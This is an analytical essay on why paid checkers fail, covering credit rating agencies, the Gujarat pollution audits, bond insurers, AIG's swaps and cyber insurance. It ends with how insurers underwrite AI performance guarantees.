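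The rise in S&P's ratings averaged about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a full category. It lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. If S&P had just adopted Moody's standards, ratings for other bonds should have risen too.

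But a higher rating can be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and prompt relative to those of agencies that investors paid. S&P's earlier ratings may therefore have been too low. Even if the whole rise was inflation, it was much smaller than the average cut of five or six steps that Moody's made to downgraded structured securities in 2008.

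### How honest ratings can still be inflated

Benmelech and Dlugosz summarise a model by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp in which every agency reports honestly and the published ratings are still too high. For example, suppose 75% of a mortgage deal deserves a triple-A rating, and each agency makes an honest, independent estimate that is equally likely to be 70%, 75% or 80%. A bank that asks one agency will get 75% on average. If it asks two and buys the higher rating, it will get 77.2% on average. With three agencies, the average rises to 78.3%.

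The bias grows when agencies disagree more. If the possible estimates were 65%, 75% and 85%, a bank that asked two agencies would get 79.4% on average. Complicated securities are harder to assess, so issuers have more to gain from shopping for ratings. Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many agencies the bank had asked, but issuers did not have to disclose this (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011, *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*).

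Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modelled rating agencies that weigh the gain from inflating a rating against the damage to their reputation. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, draw on this model to explain why concern for reputation may not prevent inflated ratings when many investors accept ratings without checking them.

The two models imply different remedies. Punishing dishonest agencies could help in the second model but not in the first, where nobody lies. In the first, the bias disappears only if the issuer can no longer choose which ratings to publish.

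### Securities with only one rating

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of shopping in 30,499 securities held by 534 CDOs. About 6% of the securities had one rating, 58% had two, 26% had three and the rest had none. After allowing for the type of security and when it was issued, they found that a single rating raised the chance of a downgrade by about six percentage points, which is consistent with shopping. Without those adjustments, the securities with one rating did better. Agencies had downgraded 13% of them by January 2008, compared with 22% of those with three, but most of the securities with one rating dated from 2004 and 2005, before the worst mortgages.

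Shopping of this kind can explain only a small part of the collapse. Six percentage points on roughly 1,850 securities comes to about 110 extra downgrades, out of 4,938 in the whole sample. The true effect could be larger, because an issuer that threatened to drop one of two agencies might have persuaded both to be lenient.

S&P rated about 70% of the securities that had only one rating. Its model for CDOs made from corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries defaulted independently, an assumption that analysts at another firm called "outdated and implausible". When S&P revised its CDO criteria in December 2005, it put parts of 18 deals under review, and no other agency had rated 14 of those deals. Issuers seem to have found the weakness in S&P's model and chosen S&P because of it.

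Investors were wary of securities with only one rating. A study by He and colleagues of mortgage securities issued between 2000 and 2006 found that, below triple-A, those with one rating paid yields about 9% higher than those with three.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDOs, reports the opposite pattern for defaults. Triple-A tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Rating shopping alone cannot explain this, but the pattern would make sense if each agency loosened its standards to match the other. The two results are not directly comparable, because Benmelech and Dlugosz counted downgrades of the securities inside CDOs, not defaults of the CDOs' own tranches.

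### Favours for large customers

Efing and Hau tested whether rating agencies were more generous to issuers that brought them more business. They studied 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, which gave them 1,404 deal-agency pairs. To score a whole deal, they converted each tranche's grade into the extra interest that investors typically demanded for it, then averaged these figures, weighted by tranche size. A lower score meant better ratings. For example, if 80% of a deal had a grade that implied 0.4% extra interest and 20% had one that implied 2%, the deal would score 0.72%.

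They then compared how different agencies rated the same issuer's deals, allowing for late payments on the underlying loans and for protections such as cash reserves and insurance. When an agency did one standard deviation more business with an issuer, the deal's score was better by 41% of the sample average. The effect was larger for complex deals and during the boom years of 2004 to 2006. This pattern suggests favouritism, because honest mistakes should not depend on how much business an issuer brings.

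Ratings shopping could explain some of this pattern, since an issuer may give more business to an agency that has already given it generous ratings. Efing and Hau's sample was mostly European, with only 52 North American deals, so it may be a poor guide to the size of the problem in American subprime mortgages.

He and colleagues found similar signs in the United States. From 2004 to 2006, securities from large issuers paid about 0.15 percentage points more interest than similarly rated ones from small issuers, and by April 2009 their prices had fallen about 10% more. Interest didn't differ significantly outside the boom years. Investors had apparently noticed some of the problem, but the extra interest didn't prevent their losses.

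### Adjustments beyond the model

The agencies blamed the collapse on events that almost nobody had foreseen. If that were the full explanation, their ratings should have followed their own models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, checked whether they did, using data from one leading agency on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007.

Griffin and Tang report in a 2009 draft that the agency's model would have allowed triple-A ratings on 63.4% of the average CDO, but the actual share was 75.5%. On a $1 billion deal, the difference is $121 million of extra triple-A securities. The adjustments were largest where the model was strictest. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest triple-A share, it allowed 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest share, the agency added almost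 nothing.

Factors the model leaves out, such as the manager's experience, insurance and other protections, could justify these adjustments but explained very little of them. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, more than 90% of the triple-A tranches met only the agency's published standard for AA. They estimated that the tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its standard.

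Griffin and Tang could not rule out that the adjustments had a reason their data missed. They also accepted the agency's assumptions about correlation, so any error in those would have made the ratings even worse. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* offers a possible motive, reporting that agencies adjusted their results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

### Competition from Fitch

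Many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this on corporate bonds in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using the growth of Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007, and it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

As Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings there, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting defaults. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times when its share was high.

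Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that defaults there were not inherently harder to predict. Ratings shopping was also an unlikely cause, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that S&P and Moody's expected lower future profits once they had a strong rival, and so had less reason to protect their reputations.

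Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), however, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. So it is unclear whether competition made ratings worse, but neither study suggests it made them stricter.

In 2006 Congress passed a law that made it easier for new agencies to gain official recognition, hoping that competition would improve ratings. There were ten recognised agencies by 2023. The Wall Street Journal examined about 30,000 ratings and found that the newer firms tended to give higher grades than the three major ones.

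### Demand from regulated investors

The role of regulation is harder to measure, because the rules applied to so much of the market at once. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) studied John Moody's first ratings, from 1909, when no rule mentioned ratings. They found that the ratings changed bond yields and narrowed the information gap between better- and worse-informed investors. Ratings can therefore be useful without a regulatory licence, but this doesn't show how much the later rules inflated them.

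A change in July 2004 provides some evidence on that. American regulators exempted banks from an accounting rule, so banks could keep securitised loans off their balance sheets without holding capital against them. He and colleagues found that mortgage securities that banks issued after this paid yields about 15% above average. Investors seem to have trusted the ratings on these securities less, as they should have if banks were now creating securities mainly to take advantage of the rules.

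### Ratings when there were no fees to win

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that the crisis tested what would happen without issuers' fees. Sales of new subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to about $350 million in 2008, so S&P had almost no new business to win by keeping its old subprime ratings high. It also badly needed to repair its reputation.

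S&P's ratings remained too high. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted losses on 292 of the 400 subprime bonds in a widely followed set of indices. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 bonds investment grade, including 24 rated triple-A. In July, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose all their principal. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade at the time, and all 257 eventually lost all their principal. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better.

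Lucas worked for UBS until 2008 and for Moody's before and after his years in banking, so he was comparing S&P with his own former employer's forecasts. The bonds' later defaults support those forecasts. A more serious problem is that S&P still had some reasons to avoid downgrades after sales collapsed. Lucas himself notes that investors dislike downgrades of bonds they own, especially when regulations depend on the ratings. Downgrades could also have helped people sue S&P over its original ratings.

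Lucas thinks it is implausible that banks would have punished S&P by taking other business elsewhere, which is a common reply to his argument. The banks had largely given up on subprime mortgages, he argues, and their own analysts were publishing gloomier forecasts than S&P's.

Even if Lucas is right about the analysts, fees may still have been the original cause. He believes that S&P lost its skill at analysing credit because issuers' fees and regulation let it make money for decades without it. His evidence therefore casts more doubt on whether banning issuers' fees would quickly fix ratings than on whether those fees helped to ruin them.

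Together, the studies suggest that issuer fees and ratings shopping made ratings worse but did not cause the whole collapse. All the agencies underestimated how many mortgages could default together, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But an agency that did not depend on a few large banks would have had less reason to add to the error or delay correcting it.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

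The Gujarat experiment randomly changed how some pollution auditors were paid and left the others alone, which none of the studies of ratings could do with agencies. Under a scheme that began in 1996, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an annual audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

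Under the old rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. These safeguards did not stop plants from looking for lenient auditors.

Under the new system, the randomly assigned auditors earned 45,000 rupees per audit from the central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the average payment stayed at 45,000 rupees, but the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

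The researchers also had the colleges check plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this to about 5%.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year). These firms reported higher pollution under the new system, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest auditors.

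In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Accurate reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

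Because the researchers chose the plants at random, they could be confident that the new system as a whole caused these improvements. The experiment could not separate the effects of the system's parts, though other evidence suggested that the bonuses helped. The researchers also thought the parts depended on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even if some measurements were repeated. An auditor who was paid more but whose work was never checked could still take a bribe.

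Credit ratings would be harder to check this way, because a second analyst can only offer another opinion about whether a bond will default, whereas an engineer can re-measure the smoke from a boiler within days.

### What became of the remedies

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed fee and software assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can decide who audits which plant. J-PAL gives no estimate of how well the statewide scheme has worked.

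Critics of the rating agencies have proposed a similar system for bonds, in which agencies would be assigned at random and paid a regulated fee from the money the bond raises. Lucas objects that agencies with a guaranteed income would cut costs instead of improving their work. The researchers in Gujarat dealt with this problem with repeat measurements and bonuses, but a bond regulator might have to wait years to learn which agencies deserved a bonus. Issuers still chose and paid their agencies when Lucas published his paper in September 2023.

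Some agencies rely on investors for their income. Efing and Hau cite a study in which Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers, was more accurate and timely than Moody's. The two firms may differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the payment model was responsible. Subscriber-paid agencies have also remained small. Lucas wants to limit an agency's income from issuers to what it earns by selling research to investors. When he wrote, issuer income was about 20 times research income, so an agency with $100 million in research sales and $2 billion in issuer fees would have to give up $1.9 billion of those fees or sell far more research.

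In 2008 the three major rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities even if the bank later chose a competitor. Lucas reports that banks avoided asking agencies they knew to be strict. Pagano and Volpin saw much the same weakness in upfront fees.

The SEC tried disclosure in 2010, changing a rule so that rating agencies not hired for a structured deal could see the data behind it and publish their own ratings. Lucas thinks this probably produced no ratings, since nobody would pay for them.

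Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, proposed that agencies give up their profits from rating new kinds of securities if the ratings turned out to be poor, unless they had warned investors about the ratings' quality. An agency has no reputation for rating a product it has never rated before, so it may have little to lose by doing it badly. The threat would be limited, because an agency that expected to make $50 million and saw a 60% chance of losing it would still expect to keep $20 million. In practice, the largest penalties came from government lawsuits, years after the ratings failed.

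Removing ratings from regulations has gone further than the other reforms to the bond market. Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, recommended it to the SEC in 1995. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended the use of ratings in federal financial regulation. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state insurance rules, also stopped using them to set insurers' capital for mortgage securities. By 2023 it was proposing to do the same for other asset-backed securities, but insurers' capital requirements for corporate bonds still depended on ratings.

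## Insurers that bore the loss and still checked badly

Rating agencies owed investors nothing when mortgage securities failed, but several other companies had promised to pay. If bearing losses makes a checker careful, these guarantors should have noticed the weak mortgages that the agencies missed.

The idea still appeals to reformers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that developers who choose and pay their own certifiers will tend to get lenient ones, and proposes mandatory insurance to create better incentives.

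### Bond insurance before the crisis

A bond insurer promises that bondholders will receive their interest on time and eventually get their principal back, even if the issuer defaults. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* (2008), the issuer typically buys this guarantee with a single payment, and the guarantee raises the bond's credit rating to the insurer's own. State laws limit these companies to one kind of insurance, so people call them monolines. The first monolines opened in the early 1970s and covered only bonds issued by American states, cities and other public bodies, which rarely default.

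In the 1990s the monolines began to guarantee securities backed by mortgages and other loans. From 2004 these securities made up more than half of their new business, according to the European Central Bank's review *“Monoline” Financial Guarantors* (2008). By the end of 2006 they had guaranteed about $2.4 trillion of securities, roughly a third of them structured products. Their premiums that year were $3.2 billion, less than 15 cents for every $100 they had insured.

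Monoline bond insurers covered the riskier bonds backed by subprime mortgages, even though they had two strong reasons to be careful. They had to pay if the securities failed, and they could hardly sell new policies without their own triple-A ratings. In March 2008 the Congressional Research Service described a common industry argument that companies with such valuable reputations were unlikely to have insured those bonds.

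They also had little capital to pay claims with. In January 2008, *MBIA, Ambac* (2008), on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, put the payments that Ambac had guaranteed at 143 times its capital, so a loss of 0.7% would have used up all of it. The guaranteed payments included many years of future interest, so they would not all have come due at once, but the margin for error was still very small.

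### One opinion counted twice

The monoline bond insurers had once examined mortgages closely. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes early mortgage securities that came with a guarantee from a bond insurer, which had analysed the deal. Banks later protected senior investors by dividing the deals into more tranches instead, and the insurers lost this work. CDO managers became the main buyers of the riskier tranches. Mark Adelson, then an analyst at Nomura, told the Commission that most of these managers were specialists in derivatives, not mortgages.

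MBIA and Ambac, the two largest monolines, took on mortgage risk again by guaranteeing the safest tranches of CDOs. The Commission found that they, like the insurer AIG, believed their own models. The monolines also depended on the rating agencies. The ECB explains that they earned their triple-A ratings by insuring only high-grade securities, which seemed unlikely to default together. If an agency rated a CDO too generously, the mistake therefore also made the CDO's guarantor look safer. The triple-A ratings of a security and its guarantor were less independent than investors may have thought.

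Schich (2008), in *Challenges related to financial guarantee insurance*, found that these guarantees played an important role in making subprime securities attractive to a wide range of investors. So the guarantors' willingness to take the risk reassured people who might otherwise have looked more closely. Government supervisors also trusted the industry's judgment. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, they recognised that CDOs and the contracts guaranteeing them could concentrate risk, but concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing.

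The trade article *Monolines in a world of pain* reports that MBIA clarified details of its $30.6 billion exposure to CDOs in December 2007. S&P estimated that MBIA would lose $3.1 billion on subprime securities and Ambac $1.8 billion, according to a press report copied in *Bond Insurer Defaults* on the housing forum Seattle Bubble. S&P was still rating many subprime bonds too highly when it made these forecasts. In the year to March 2008, Ambac's shares lost nearly 90% of their value.

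A smaller monoline, ACA, had sold some guarantees that required it to post collateral if its own rating fell. After S&P cut its rating to junk, its customers agreed to waive this requirement until 18 January 2008, presumably because ACA did not have the money.

Monoline downgrades also hurt cities and towns, because the municipal bonds a monoline had insured could lose their triple-A rating when it lost its own. The ECB reports that these borrowers faced failed bond auctions and difficulty raising money, although they had nothing to do with subprime lending and had paid for the guarantees.

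### AIG's swaps

AIG was the world's largest insurance company by market value during the housing boom. Its financial products unit sold credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller makes up the lost value if the bond defaults. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that by the end of 2007 AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt, five and a half times its equity of $95.8 billion.

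Most of these swaps did little harm. European banks had bought $379 billion of them, mainly to reduce the capital that regulators required them to hold, and these lost only about 0.1% of their value in 2008. But AIG eventually lost more than $30 billion on swaps covering $78 billion of CDOs, many of which contained mortgages.

The unit was confident that the safest tranches would never suffer a real loss, and it set nothing aside even for a fall in their market price. Gene Park, one of its managing directors, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it always tried to arrange "virtually riskless" deals that earned a small premium. An insurer that thinks a loss is almost impossible has almost no reason to pay for an inspection, however much it would lose if it were wrong.

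AIG lost its triple-A rating in 2005. Maurice Greenberg, whom the board had forced out as chief executive that spring, later said it would have been logical to leave the swap business or cut it back. Instead, AIG sold more than half of its swaps after the downgrades.

The unit decided to stop in December 2005, but it completed deals that were already under way. Managers of some of the CDOs it had covered could also replace old mortgages with new ones, including the especially bad loans of 2006 and 2007. William Merrill had warned that a product could similarly change after passing a test.

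Meanwhile, another part of AIG was buying more mortgage securities. It lent out bonds belonging to AIG's life insurers, took cash as collateral, and invested much of the cash in assets that depended on house prices. These investments accelerated after 2005 and lost about $21 billion in 2008. The same shareholders bore the losses of both units, but one unit's growing caution evidently did not spread to the other.

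AIG also had to find cash before most of the CDOs had defaulted. Its contracts required collateral when the CDOs fell in price or when agencies downgraded AIG. On 12 September 2008 its customers were demanding $23.4 billion in total. Three days later all three major agencies cut AIG's rating, and the demands rose to $32 billion, of which AIG had paid $19.6 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York intervened the next day, and the government eventually made $182.3 billion available. AIG lost $99.3 billion in 2008, more than its equity at the start of the year.

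AIG's executives maintained that the securities would pay in full if everyone waited. McDonald and Paulson tested this claim by tracking the CDOs the government took over. By October 2014, 59% of them had suffered write-downs, totaling 12% of their original value, and more losses were possible. The executives were wrong, but the losses were much smaller than prices implied in late 2008, when the government paid 47% of face value. AIG's failure to plan for demands for cash may have hurt it as much as its failure to examine the mortgages.

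### How a ruinous risk can be profitable

A guarantor with $100 million of capital might be offered $20 million a year to insure $10 billion of mortgage securities. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a housing crash that causes $2 billion of losses on them. The expected loss is $40 million a year, twice the premium, so a company that could pay every claim would refuse.

This guarantor cannot pay every claim. In a normal year it earns $20 million, and in a crash it loses its $100 million of capital and closes. It gains an average of $17.6 million a year (98% × $20 million minus 2% × $100 million). In a crash, the investors receive the guarantor's capital and that year's premium, $120 million in all, and bear the remaining $1.88 billion of losses.

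Limited capital also weakens the incentive to check. For a guarantor that keeps the whole risk, the earlier condition for inspecting becomes

c < (p0 − p1) × min(L, K)

where the cost c and the loss probabilities p0 and p1 are as before, and min(L, K) is the loss L or the most the guarantor can pay, K, whichever is smaller. If a $5 million review of the loans halved the chance of the $2 billion loss, it would prevent $20 million of expected losses a year. It would save the guarantor only 1% of $120 million, or $1.2 million, so the guarantor would skip it. With $2 billion of capital, it would pay for the review.

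Trout uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for companies that lack the assets to cover the harm they may cause. Diamond's bank avoided much of this problem by spreading its loans among many firms. But the hundreds of mortgage securities that a guarantor insured all depended on one housing market, so it would face either hardly any claims or more than it could pay.

Delay made the bargain even better for employees. In the example, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a crash, in which case managers who take a tenth of each year's profit will have collected $20 million. The London subsidiary that ran AIG's swap business paid out a share of new earnings as bonuses, and its head, Joseph Cassano, was sometimes paid twice as much as AIG's chief executive. Life Insurance International reports that Cassano was still receiving a consulting fee of $1 million a month in September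 2008.

Citigroup had the same problem. It promised to buy short-term debt issued by CDOs if nobody else would, and it paid the traders who arranged the deals without regard to later losses. According to an internal document, the traders had a reason to charge little for the promise, since that would help them sell more CDOs and earn more fees.

Guarantors also earned more by insuring more. Naked Capitalism complained that guarantors charged only a fraction of what investors demanded for bearing the same risk, and that even investors were demanding too little. A guarantor that examined the loans and raised its price would probably have lost the deal to a competitor.

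Expecting a rescue can also encourage carelessness, but there is less evidence that it did here. The government's help allowed AIG to pay its swap customers about $17.7 billion in further collateral, so trusting a weak guarantor hurt them less than they might have feared. But many had negotiated for collateral in advance, which suggests they weren't counting on a rescue. The monolines had even less reason to expect a rescue, and New York's insurance regulator tried and failed to arrange one in early 2008.

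Even with these incentives, the guarantors may not have known they were gambling. AIG bought mortgage securities for its own account, which suggests that many people there believed the securities were safe. Limited capital and early bonuses may have caused harm by making it unprofitable to question that belief.

The Commission blamed deregulation for part of AIG's failure. Insurance Journal (2011) quotes the Commission's conclusion that AIG would have had to maintain adequate capital if regulators had treated the swaps as insurance. That might have prevented the worst of the failure, but the monolines were regulated insurers, and state regulators generally let them guarantee subsidiaries that sold swaps, even though they could not sell swaps directly.

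### Cyber insurers and the questionnaire

Cyber insurance covers the costs of data breaches, ransomware and other attacks on computer systems. The market grew after a 2002 California law required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information, and those notices led to lawsuits. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and offer discounts for them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers.

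*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff, argues that insurers' checks on cybersecurity largely failed. They report that insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires, which ask whether a company encrypts its data or uses multi-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity. A company can truthfully answer yes even if it encrypts its data badly or has left old accounts without the second login step. The insurer also has only the customer's word for these answers, so the questionnaires do not verify the company's security.

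Most insurers then based the premium on the company's revenue and industry. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $30,000 a year for one customer's breaches, and better security costing $15,000 a year would reduce this to $10,000. The improvement would save more than it costs, but if the premium stays the same, the insurer keeps the $20,000 saving and the customer pays the $15,000. The customer would also avoid some deductibles and losses the policy excludes, but these may add up to less than $15,000.

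More thorough checks are available. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers have worked with technology firms on security assessments. But brokers and customers press for quick, unintrusive checks, and an insurer that insists on more may lose business to one that doesn't.

Insurers have also learned less from claims than officials expected. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Even an insurer's files may not record which protections a customer had when an attack succeeded. The lawyers whom insurers provide to manage the response sometimes keep this information out of the record because people suing the customer could use it. That reduces the cost of the claim, but it also makes later claims harder to prevent.

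An insurer may save money by paying a ransom that costs less than rebuilding the customer's systems. *The Dark Side of Insurance* points out that such payments help hackers finance further attacks, which increase the demand for insurance. It also raises the possibility that insurers would cooperate to keep risks high. That incentive is theoretical, and the increase in ransomware initially cost insurers money.

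Unlike the bond insurers, cyber insurers protected themselves from ruin by limiting how much cover they sold, keeping deductibles high, and often excluding attacks by foreign states or attacks on critical infrastructure. Bearing the loss led them to limit their own exposure, but did much less to make them examine their customers' security.

### Tighter underwriting after ransomware

Defenders of cyber insurance reply that insurers did become stricter once they lost money. After an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Many insurers now require controls such as encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyber risk in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard.

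The higher premiums are good evidence that insurers respond to losses, but not that customers became safer. An insurer that pays $80 in claims for every $100 of premium will pay only $27 per $100 if it triples its prices, even if hackers do as much damage as before. The spread of multi-factor authentication is more relevant, but companies that read about ransomware had their own reasons to adopt it. A convincing test would compare attacks on companies whose insurers required it with attacks on similar companies whose insurers did not. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best.

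The ransomware losses may also have eased the competitive pressure to keep checks light, because they gave many insurers a reason to ask hard questions at the same time. Insurers have since had an industry data organisation, CyberAcuView, for sharing what they learn, and Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to imitate it.

### The general case against regulation by insurance

In 2022 Schwarcz and another law professor, Kenneth Abraham, criticised what they called the regulation thesis, the claim that insurers can reduce harm much as a regulator does. Ben-Shahar and Logue are among its best-known supporters. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers try to control moral hazard, but argue that this usually only undoes harm that insurance itself has caused.

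A hypothetical factory would lose an average of $100,000 a year to fires if its owner had no insurance. Full insurance makes the owner less careful, and the average rises to $140,000. The insurer then adds a deductible and sends an inspector, which brings it down to $115,000. The insurer can truthfully say that it prevented $25,000 of losses a year, but losses are still $15,000 higher than they would be without insurance.

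To show that insurance makes the world safer, its supporters need to compare insured customers with similar uninsured ones, which neither Atkinson nor Fitch did.

Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers can often do better. In Trout's summary of the critics' examples, insurers have failed to work together, charged too little to win customers, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. For these reasons, critics object to proposals to use compulsory insurance against problems such as police misconduct, gun violence and AI accidents. The cyber research fits this argument well, but Schwarcz contributed to both, so they are not fully independent.

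Trout replies that everyone agrees insurance sometimes reduces harm, and that the useful question is when. He says it does so under two conditions. First, policyholders must have some reason to be too careless even without insurance, such as overconfidence, too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, or the hope of a government rescue. Second, the insurer must correct more carelessness than it creates. Trout sees the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because companies' own customers already punish them for many ordinary product failures. But catastrophic losses are also the most likely to exceed an insurer's capital, as happened to the guarantors of mortgage securities.

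### When bearing the loss produces careful checking

An insurer needs enough money to pay for its mistakes, including several at once. The factory mutuals split the coverage of large mills among themselves and avoided crowded city districts, so a fire in one mill cost each insurer enough to justify inspections but not enough to ruin it.

To check well, an insurer also needs signs of trouble before a disaster. The Boston Manufacturers Mutual paid for an average of 39 fires a year over its first half-century, so it could learn which precautions failed. Boilers exploded too rarely for that, but mechanics could find an overloaded safety valve before the boiler exploded. The monoline bond insurers had long experience with municipal bonds but learned little from it about mortgages. Missing proof of borrowers' incomes could have served as a warning, but only to a guarantor that looked at the loans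 and took the missing proof seriously.

For an insurer to check risks well, an inspector's findings have to affect the price, the terms or the decision to insure, and the people who make that decision have to share in later losses. The mill owners met both conditions because they owned the insurer and had to install sprinklers to keep their policies. In contrast, AIG's managers earned bonuses long before the claims arrived, and many cyber insurers charged careful and careless companies the same price.

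Even a well-funded insurer with patient managers will not inspect if it has a cheaper way to avoid the loss. It can exclude the danger from the policy, lower the coverage limit or pass most of the risk to a reinsurer. Inspection becomes worthwhile when customers insist on substantial cover for that danger and the insurer keeps enough of the risk to gain from reducing it.

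## How AI performance guarantees work

An AI performance guarantee resembles bond insurance, in which insurers promised to pay if borrowers didn't. The vendor promises its customer a measured result from an AI system, such as catching 99% of fraudulent payments, and compensates the customer if the system falls short. An insurer may then agree to cover what the vendor owes. Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that the product, aiSure, had few buyers at first. Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team in 2021, after demand had picked up.

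### From a promise to a policy

The vendor first chooses a measurable result that matters to its customers. Dennis Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at the insurer Mosaic, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A vendor might promise that a property model's valuations will fall within 10% of the final sale price, or that a quality-control system will detect 95% of defects.

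The insurer then examines the model. Munich Re looks at how the vendor built, monitors and updates it, then uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. Mosaic also requires records that compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes to judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic.

Next, the parties agree on a metric, a threshold and a period. They also need to settle who counts the errors, what each error is worth and the most the insurer will pay. The trigger is the measured event that makes the policy pay, such as an error rate above the threshold.

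If the trigger is met, the vendor owes its customer compensation and the insurer covers that debt up to the limit. Nobody has to show that the vendor was negligent. Mixides (2026) calls this structure "parametric-like" in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. Parametric insurance pays when a measurement, such as wind speed, crosses a set level, which avoids a long investigation of the loss.

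Several companies may back one guarantee. Under an arrangement announced in February 2026, Mosaic underwrites and sells cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, while Munich Re supplies analysis and reinsurance. The companies' announcement, as Mixides reports it, omits how they divide losses, so it is unclear how much each would gain from checking a model carefully.

Armilla, an AI insurance start-up, works as a managing general agent for other insurers. Its *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* lists Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re as backers of the company's performance warranty.

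### A guarantee in numbers

A vendor tests a model that sorts invoices on 2,000 cases, and it makes 60 errors, a rate of 3%. Another 2,000 cases would probably give a slightly different rate. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the error rate in the test and n is the number of cases. Here the interval runs from about 2.25% to 3.75%.

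The vendor guarantees an error rate of at most 4% over the next 100,000 invoices and promises $50 for each error above that. The model then gets 6% of them wrong, which is 2,000 more errors than the guarantee allowed, so the policy pays $100,000. The customer bears the cost of the first 4,000 errors, which comes to $200,000 if each one costs $50.

If the vendor had guaranteed an error rate of at most 10%, the policy would have paid nothing for the same 6,000 errors. The insurer backs only the error rate stated in the guarantee, so a buyer who doesn't know that rate learns very little about the product from hearing that it is insured.

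A very demanding guarantee can mislead buyers too. The podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a 100% guarantee for a system that detects faults in solar panels and a 99.9% guarantee for one that prevents card fraud. An insurer can back a 100% guarantee without believing that the model is perfect. If the invoice vendor promised $50 for every error, an insurer that expected a 3% error rate would expect to pay $150,000 and could charge a premium higher than that. A buyer would need to know the premium as well as the threshold to work out what the insurer believes about the model.

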